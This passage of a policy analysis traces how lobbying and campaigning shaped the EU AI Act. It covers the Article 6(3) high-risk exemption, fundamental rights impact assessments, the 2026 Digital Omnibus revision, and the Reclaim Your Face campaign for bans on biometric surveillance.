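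During the trilogue the Commission proposed a "filter" instead. It set three conditions under which a system posed no significant risk and left the provider to judge whether its system met them. The final law has four. Under Article 6(3), a listed system escapes the high-risk label if its provider intends it to do any one of the following:

- "perform a narrow procedural task";
- "improve the result of a previously completed human activity";
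- "detect decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns", without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- "perform a preparatory task to an assessment" that is relevant to a use on the list.

Drafting questions for a teacher fits the last condition. The provider can start selling the tool without any authority's approval once it has written down its reasoning and entered the tool in an EU database. But a system that profiles people is always high-risk, so a tool that picked questions for each pupil from their past results would probably lose the exemption.

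OpenAI got what it wanted on this point. Daniel Leufer of Access Now told Perrigo that an exemption added after the White Paper "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". In December 2022 the Council, whose officials had received the paper, adopted a position that exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. But many companies had been asking for this kind of flexibility, so the timing is weak evidence of OpenAI's own influence. The exam tool is also a persuasive example on its merits, which may have helped more than who presented it.

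### Who wanted the exemption, and who objected

Snap objected to the high-risk label for biometric categorisation (sorting people by bodily features), and Spotify expressed concern about the high-risk categories without specifying which. Uber told the Commission it was "problematic" that all AI used in employment counted as high-risk without a case-by-case assessment, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Uber's complaint shows why campaigners distrusted the argument, since AI used in employment includes systems that help decide whether a driver keeps working. Such a system can do far more damage than one that drafts a job description.

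Microsoft welcomed Parliament's opt-out but opposed the duty to notify. It argued that the authorities lacked the resources to handle notifications, and that companies should assess their systems internally and show the result only on request. The final law largely adopted this approach. It dropped the three-month review and lets authorities ask for the assessment, but it added a requirement to register in the database, which Microsoft had not asked for.

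These papers went to the Commission and to governments. They show what the companies wanted, but not who persuaded members of Parliament to create the exemption.

More than a hundred civil society organisations called the opt-out a "dangerous loophole" that let a company "unilaterally decide" whether the law applied to it. Parliament's own legal service found in an opinion on the Commission's filter that the text "leaves wide room to producers to decide autonomously" whether their systems are high-risk, which seemed to contradict the Act's general aim. Negotiators made some adjustments and agreed the filter in principle in late October 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that they largely ignored the opinion.

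The objection is stronger in practice than in law. An authority can examine a system that its provider has exempted, overrule the provider and fine it for misclassifying the system to avoid the rules. But it can only do this for systems it knows about, and by the time it learns of one, the system's decisions may have been affecting people for some time. This is why the database entry became the main issue when the Commission reopened the Act.

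### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Campaigners' largest gain on high-risk systems was a duty on deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. Parliament's 2023 position imposed it on nearly all deployers of these systems. They also had to involve representatives of the people affected where possible, and to refrain from using the system if they could not find a way to reduce the risks. The duty fell on deployers because a provider can test a fraud-detection system in general, but only the welfare office that buys it knows whose benefits it will stop. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that thousands of people in countries including the Netherlands and Australia have been falsely accused of social security fraud because of biased algorithms.

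The fundamental rights impact assessment survived the trilogue in a narrower form. Article 27 of the Act applies it to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it may harm and what they will do if it goes wrong, and must notify the authority of the results. Negotiators dropped the duty to refrain from use and made consulting those affected a recommendation. The article doesn't cover most private employers, so a retailer that screens job applicants with AI need not carry out an assessment.

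Parliament kept the fundamental rights impact assessment for public administration, where the best-known scandals had occurred, but lost it across most of the private sector. The exemption in Article 6 narrows the requirement further, because users of a system don't have to carry out the assessment if the provider has classed the system as not high-risk. Campaigners also won people the right to complain to an authority and, for many decisions based on high-risk systems, the right to an explanation.

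### Whether business opposed regulation as such

Campaigners often describe the companies as opponents of regulation, and the companies say they support it. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) tested these claims against responses to a public consultation that the Commission held from February to June 2020, before it drafted the Act. The study covered 505 of the 1,216 contributions, excluding those from unidentified respondents, private citizens and organisations outside the EU. Companies and business associations submitted 201 of the 505.

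The researchers built two scores from the questionnaire, each the average of six answers on a scale from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). One covers concerns about AI, such as discrimination and danger to safety. The other covers support for mandatory requirements, such as those on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. They estimated the average of each score for each type of respondent.

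| Type of respondent | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academia | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than everyone else and wanted laxer rules, but they still rated mandatory requirements as more than "important". Technology firms' support for these requirements averaged 4.06 and other businesses' averaged 4.22, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. Business support for requirements was about 4.4 where the sector was weakest and 4.1 where it was strongest.

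So business as a whole did not oppose regulation as such, at least in 2020. But the six questions covered which requirements should exist, not which systems should have to meet them. A company could sincerely give human oversight a 5 while expecting its own products to fall outside the rules, and the lobbying on Article 6 looks much like that. Respondents may also be more agreeable in a regulator's public questionnaire than in a private letter. The technology category had only 52 respondents, so it is weak evidence about Google or Microsoft in particular.

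### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed deleting the duty to register exempted systems, postponing the high-risk duties, and letting more companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared these changes with technology industry lobby papers in January 2026. The European Parliament and Council adopted the final law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, in 2026.

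| Issue | What industry asked for | Commission's proposal | Law of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of exempted systems | DOT Europe: drop it. DigitalEurope: abolish registration of AI systems altogether | Delete it | Keep it, with less information to enter |
| Start of high-risk duties | DigitalEurope: at least 12 months after technical standards are published. Meta: pause the Act | Tie the start to the availability of standards, with final deadlines | Fixed dates in 2027 and 2028 |
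| Sensitive data for bias checks | Google: allow it for all AI systems and general-purpose models | Extend it beyond high-risk systems | Extend it, but only where "strictly necessary" |

The closest match is on registration. DOT Europe asked the Commission to drop the registration duty for systems exempt under Article 6(3), and the Commission proposed doing so. The change would also have brought the law close to what Microsoft wanted in 2023. Leufer called the result "the biggest, most ridiculous loophole in the AI Act". Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl overstate the effect when they write that the change would remove any possibility of public oversight, since providers would still have had to document their assessment and hand it over on request. But without registration, authorities would often not have known which providers to ask.

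The comparison is weaker evidence of industry influence over the delay. Industry had campaigned for it with support from the Trump administration, but the standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and several governments had not set up their supervisory authorities. According to the adopted law, these were the reasons for the delay, and the revision does not reduce protection. Companies also have a role in setting the standards. An anonymous participant in technical standard-setting told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2023 that large technology firms lead the work because few NGOs have the time. That is evidence that the firms influence what the standards contain, but not that they delayed them.

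Google, Meta and Microsoft did not reply to the comparison. DigitalEurope rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's claims in a second report, but the Business and Human Rights Centre lists that response under lobbying on another planned law, the Digital Fairness Act.

### What Parliament changed

IMCO and LIBE again led jointly. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member, was co-rapporteur for IMCO, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew, for LIBE. MLex's *EU lawmakers’ leading roles for AI Act overhaul are falling into place* had named McNamara among the leads in January 2026. Technology associations asked Parliament for delay and fewer duties. More than 130 organisations appealed against the Omnibus, and Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl urged members to reject it. Meta met four far-right members in the week of 8 December 2025, and most of the entries for these meetings mentioned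 the Omnibus.

Kokalari was openly sympathetic to simplification. In the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, she asked for "predictable, stop-the-clock, simplified rules", and ComplexDiscovery reports that she presented the changes as a way to keep technology companies in Europe. Industry made the same argument, but it was common in the EPP, so she could have held it without being lobbied.

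Parliament adopted its position in March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to its press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The majority was wide enough that it did not depend on the far-right members Meta had been meeting. Members replaced the Commission's movable start date with fixed dates and added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make nude images of real people. They also wanted lighter AI Act duties for products already covered by their own safety laws, such as toys and medical devices.

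Parliament's negotiators reached a deal with the Council on 7 May. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports that the deal restored registration for systems that providers consider exempt. The Commission had accepted industry's demand to remove this requirement, but the two elected sides of the negotiation, members and governments, rejected it. The adopted law describes registration as "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability.

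Industry had more success in delaying the rules. The duties for systems on the Annex III list now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Companies got the longest delay the Commission had proposed, but not the open-ended one that DigitalEurope's formula would have allowed if the standards had kept running late. The fundamental rights impact assessment also moves to the new dates.

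The practical effect of the delay lasts longer than 16 months. A provider that lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the duties start can generally keep selling the same model without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years.

Parliament got only part of what it wanted on products. The Act will no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules. For other products, the Commission may limit duties under the Act where product law already gives the same protection. A narrower definition of "safety component" also excludes AI that only assists users or improves performance. Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, describes the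 deal as a loosening of industry's duties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real, arguing that the excessive demands on high-risk systems remain and have only been delayed. Both descriptions fit, because the revision loosened some duties but postponed far more than it repealed.

Support had fallen by the final vote on 16 June, when 423 members voted in favour, 57 voted against and 174 abstained (European Parliament, *AI Act*). The regulation entered into force on 27 July (COBALT, *Digital Omnibus on AI*).

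The ban on AI-made intimate images has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers realistic sexual or nude depictions of identifiable people without their consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. Providers may not sell a system intended to produce such images, or one that foreseeably and repeatably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. The provider of a general image generator can therefore break the law even if nobody designed the system for this. Deployers break it only if they use a system for that purpose. *歐盟人工智能法案關鍵時程延宕 歐洲議會投票通過修正案* (林, 2026) reports that LIBE's co-rapporteur said these apps target real people, overwhelmingly women, to humiliate and objectify them.

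## The campaign to ban biometric surveillance in public places

While companies sought lighter duties, digital rights groups wanted the Act to ban some uses of AI. Their main target was remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance by their faces, gait or other bodily features. These systems can work live ("real-time"), comparing everyone who passes a camera with a watchlist, or retrospectively, searching recordings hours or months later. The groups also wanted to ban biometric categorisation (sorting people by traits such as ethnicity or gender), emotion recognition (inferring feelings from a face or voice) and predictive policing (estimating who will commit a crime).

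Campaigners' main objection was that a live system cannot look for one person without scanning everybody. If a system wrongly flags one face in a thousand, it will produce about 100 false alarms a day at a station with 100,000 daily passengers, even when nobody on the watchlist passes through. Better software would reduce the errors, but people could still be afraid to attend a protest or visit a clinic if the police could find out they were there. Amnesty International (2023) argued that no technical or other fix could make remote identification compatible with human rights law. Campaigners considered retrospective searches just as harmful, because the police could use them to trace journalists or people seeking reproductive healthcare. They also considered emotion recognition pseudo-science.

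### The case for police use

The most persuasive opposing argument concerned missing children. In the plenary debate of 13 June 2023, Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch EPP member, said that 76 per cent of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours (European Parliament, *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)*, 2023). He wanted exceptions to the ban for finding missing children, preventing terrorist attacks and catching serious criminals.

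Lenaers's figure shows that speed matters, but it also supports the campaigners' main worry. Cameras can help within three hours only if the authorities have already installed them, with the software, wherever the child might be. The police could leave the software off until a judge approved a search, but the public would have to trust that it stayed off. Rob Rooken, a Dutch ECR member, warned in the same debate that exceptions for terrorists and missing children would gradually spread to other suspects. Petar Vitanov of the S&D argued that criminals would find ways to fool the cameras, but this is a weaker argument against using them to find missing children, who do not usually try to avoid detection.

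Most governments sided with the EPP. They agreed in late 2022 to allow live identification in certain police situations, and the Hawaii Tribune-Herald (2023) reported that several regarded this as a red line. Germany and Austria openly disagreed with the Council's position.

### How Reclaim Your Face worked

Reclaim Your Face was a coalition of about 80 organisations, including EDRi and Access Now. Its main public action was a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition asking the European Commission to propose a law. The Commission must respond to such a petition if it attracts a million signatures. The signatories had to come from at least seven countries, according to EDRi's *New ECI calls Europeans to stand together* (2021).

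The petition closed on 1 August 2022 with "almost 80 thousand" signatures, according to Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!*. That was about 8 per cent of the number it needed, and almost 30,000 of them came from Germany. The campaign says it refused to buy targeted social media advertising, which all six successful initiatives up to then had used. It also quotes an unnamed insider at the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, who called the petition the "most politically powerful ECI ever". Since the petition failed, any influence on Parliament must have come from other parts of the campaign.

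The coalition's direct work with members is a more plausible source. In spring 2022 its groups from Italy, Germany, France and Belgium met Benifei, Tudorache and Birgit Sippel, a German S&D member. Fifty-three organisations signed an open letter. The coalition wanted members to table amendments that would extend the Commission's proposed ban to private companies and public bodies other than the police, cover retrospective identification, delete the exceptions, and deal with categorisation and emotion recognition. Four members of the committees officially supported the campaign: Patrick Breyer and Marcel Kolaja of the Greens group, and Kateřina Konečná and Anne-Sophie Pelletier of the Left.

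### Parliament's path to a ban

Parliament first took a position in October 2021, when it voted by 377 to 248 for a non-binding resolution on AI in policing. According to Reclaim Your Face's *Our voices have been heard*, the resolution called for a ban on police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public spaces. It asked only for a moratorium on facial recognition, until the police could show that their use of it respected fundamental rights. Some members, particularly from the EPP, had tried to weaken the text.

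The amendments of June 2022 showed wide support for a stricter law, though less than the campaign's headline figures suggest. Reclaim Your Face's *Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban on biometric mass surveillance* reports that 24 members "representing 158 MEPs" demanded a complete ban. Only those 24 tabled the amendments. The 158 includes the members of political groups on whose behalf some of the 24 negotiated the Act or tabled amendments.

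The campaign's total of 177 supporters of a stronger ban appears to use the same method. It is the sum of the 158, another 18 members who wanted a full ban on live identification only, and one who wanted to remove the exceptions. Counting only individuals gives 43. That figure understates the support, because a group's negotiator carries more weight than an ordinary member, but the other members of those groups had not yet voted. Few members openly opposed a ban. Three from the EPP wanted to classify remote identification as high-risk instead of banning it, and 14 members, including both EPP shadow rapporteurs, wanted a less restrictive ban.

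Support from Renew then gave the ban a likely majority. Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public* reports that Tudorache said in September 2022 that most of his group now supported it. He said exemptions for the police would make control and accountability very difficult. Biometric Update calls this a U-turn, since he had earlier seen a legitimate role for the technology in policing. But he had changed his mind by May, when he promised to table amendments for a broader ban.

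IMCO and LIBE approved the compromise text on 11 May 2023 by 83 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023). Twenty-six of the 29 EPP members who voted supported it, including Lenaers. Arba Kokalari, later IMCO's co-rapporteur for the 2026 revision, was one of the two who opposed it. Konečná and Pelletier also voted against it, although it contained most of the bans they had campaigned for. Konečná later told the plenary that the text's rules on AI in employment and education were too weak.

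Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* reports that the EPP had already secured an exception in the compromise for retrospective police searches authorised by a court. Other groups were therefore surprised when it proposed new amendments in June that would have restored the exceptions for live identification. According to The European Conservative, the EPP said it had kept the freedom to propose changes, but the other groups disputed this.

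On 14 June the plenary rejected the amendments. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso (2023), in *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*, report that members backed the ban by 335 votes to 235 and rejected by 327 to 233 an EPP recital saying that benefits such as children's safety could outweigh the risks. EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) reports majorities of 38 to 94 in the biometric votes. The 94-vote margin on the recital falls within that range, but the 100-vote margin on the ban does not. Parliament's minutes record only that members approved the text, and the figures are left to an annex. The whole position passed by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, so the final vote is a poor measure of how divided members were on facial recognition.

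Campaigners lost one close vote that day, on whether to ban AI that watches for suspicious behaviour in public without identifying anyone. Patrick Breyer's *Historic vote* (2023) gives the result as 277 for and 306 against, with 38 abstentions. France planned to use this kind of AI at the 2024 Olympics.

### From Parliament's text to the law

The trilogue kept some form of ban on five of the six main practices. Parliament adopted the agreed text on 13 March 2024, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions (European Parliament, 2024).

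| Practice | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Final law, Article 5 unless stated |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public | Ban for everyone, without exceptions | Ban on police use only, with exceptions for victims and missing people, serious threats and suspects of listed crimes |
| Retrospective identification | Ban, except for police investigating a serious crime with a court's authorisation | No ban; high-risk duties, and authorisation for targeted police searches (Article 26) |
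| Biometric categorisation | Ban on sorting by sensitive traits, including gender and ethnicity | Ban on inferring race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with an exception for some police uses |
| Emotion recognition | Ban in policing, border control, work and education | Ban in work and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Untargeted collection of face images from the internet or CCTV for recognition databases | Ban | Ban |
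| Predictive policing | Ban on predictions based on profiling, personality traits, location or past crimes | Ban on predicting a person's crimes solely from profiling or personality traits |

Only the ban on collecting face images survived largely intact. Most of the campaign's losses benefited the police. For example, the Act bans employers from using AI to read workers' emotions but lets the police use it on suspects. The ban on predictive policing is also easy to avoid because it covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling, and a department can combine a profile with other information. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for national security.

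In Reclaim Your Face's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024), EDRi's Ella Jakubowska calls the bans "full of holes" and says the Act takes a step towards legalising live facial recognition. The first criticism is fair, particularly for policing, but the second needs qualifying because the Act does not itself authorise the police to use live identification. A country must first pass its own law, and each use generally needs prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The Act is also narrower than the Commission's draft, which allowed searches for people suspected of any of 32 types of crime, including trafficking in endangered plants. The final list has 16, though one is the broad category of environmental crime.

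Campaigners still gained a good deal compared with the Commission's 2021 proposal, which did not ban emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, predictive policing or the mass collection of face images. Jakubowska also values the precedent that some AI is unacceptable in a democracy, a point she says industry and conservative lawmakers resisted.

### Migration and borders

Parliament was much less receptive to demands on behalf of migrants. The plenary rejected the bans campaigners wanted on AI that profiles people to judge whether they pose a risk, and on systems that forecast migration so that authorities can stop people reaching the border. Campaigners feared that forecasts would help border guards carry out pushbacks, in which guards force people back without considering their asylum claims.

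Parliament proposed applying the Act's duties for high-risk systems to border surveillance and migration forecasting, and wanted the Act to cover the EU's large migration databases. Caterina Rodelli, in Access Now's *Historic vote in the European Parliament* (2023), nevertheless accused Parliament of drawing "a thick line between the haves and the have nots". Tudorache argued that the general bans would protect migrants too. EDRi was right to doubt this, since many border systems assess documents and travel histories without scanning faces in public places.

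The final law dropped Parliament's ban on emotion recognition at borders, so border forces may use AI that supposedly detects whether an asylum seeker is lying, subject to the high-risk rules. It also gave existing EU migration databases until the end of 2030 to comply. Authorities register high-risk systems used in policing, migration and border control in a non-public section of the EU database.

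### What moved Parliament

Reclaim Your Face credits its own work for much of Parliament's shift. The best evidence is that Tudorache, who had doubted that a ban was the right approach, announced his amendments after the coalition met him in 2022. But Reclaim Your Face attributes his decision to the views of colleagues in most of the political groups, and then suggests that the campaign had influenced those colleagues. The order of events is consistent with either the meeting or his colleagues having persuaded him.

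The EU's data protection authorities may also have influenced Parliament. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, jointly called for a ban on automated recognition of human features in public, including faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice and other "biometric or behavioural signals". Parliament's resolution four months later contains nearly the same list, so members probably took it from the authorities. The authorities also wanted to ban most emotion recognition and categorisation by sensitive traits. Reclaim Your Face counts their call among its own successes, but the authorities were independent regulators with their own reasons. Members wary of campaigners could also cite the regulators' opinion more easily.

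Some MEPs needed little persuading to support a ban. Breyer and Kolaja had made digital rights central to their politics, and Rooken, on the right, opposed both live and retrospective identification. Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* calls the bans "a big win for our group", which had long campaigned against facial recognition.

Part of Renew also had a domestic reason to support a ban. In November 2021 Germany's new coalition, which included Svenja Hahn's liberal party, promised to rule out biometric recognition in public, so the party could hardly support it in the European Parliament. Party politics also helped hold the majority together in June 2023, because the EPP's late amendments made the vote about keeping a deal. Benifei said afterwards, "It's better to respect pacts. Otherwise, you lose face."

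Many of the organisations that won on facial recognition also lobbied Parliament on migration and lost. Surveillance in public places threatens every voter, and members from the Left to the ECR could oppose it without appearing soft on migration. The campaign probably mattered most in giving sympathetic members detailed demands and keeping retrospective identification on the agenda when even Tudorache did not support banning it. The campaign is much less likely to have created the majority. Civil society had only about one in eight of members' recorded AI meetings in the January 2023 count, so access alone cannot explain the result.

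### The bans since February 2025

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and the Commission published guidelines on them two days later. The guidelines are not binding, but they show that small differences can decide whether a use is banned. For example, a call centre may not use AI to track its employees' anger from their voices, but the ban does not stop it from tracking customers' anger this way. Since August 2025, companies that break the bans have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined, including the police, whose uses are the most disputed.

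Hungary soon became the main test. In March 2025 its parliament made it possible to ban Budapest Pride and extended police facial recognition to minor offences, including attending a banned assembly. Rights groups, including EDRi, argued that this broke the AI Act and urged the Commission to intervene. Attending a march is far less serious than the crimes for which the Act permits live identification.

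It was legally unclear whether the Hungarian system counted as live. The police could take images from cameras and send them to a forensic institute for matching. This could still count as live because the Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays, so that nobody can avoid the ban by waiting a little. If matching took long enough to count as retrospective, only the weaker rules would apply, because negotiators had dropped Parliament's ban on retrospective searches. The march went ahead in June 2025 with a huge crowd, and the police later said they would not take action against those who had attended.

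The 2026 revision added a ban on AI-made intimate images, but campaigners' remaining work on facial recognition is mostly at the national level. Police can use live identification only if a national law allows it, so Reclaim Your Face now wants to keep the Act's exceptions out of member states' legislation.
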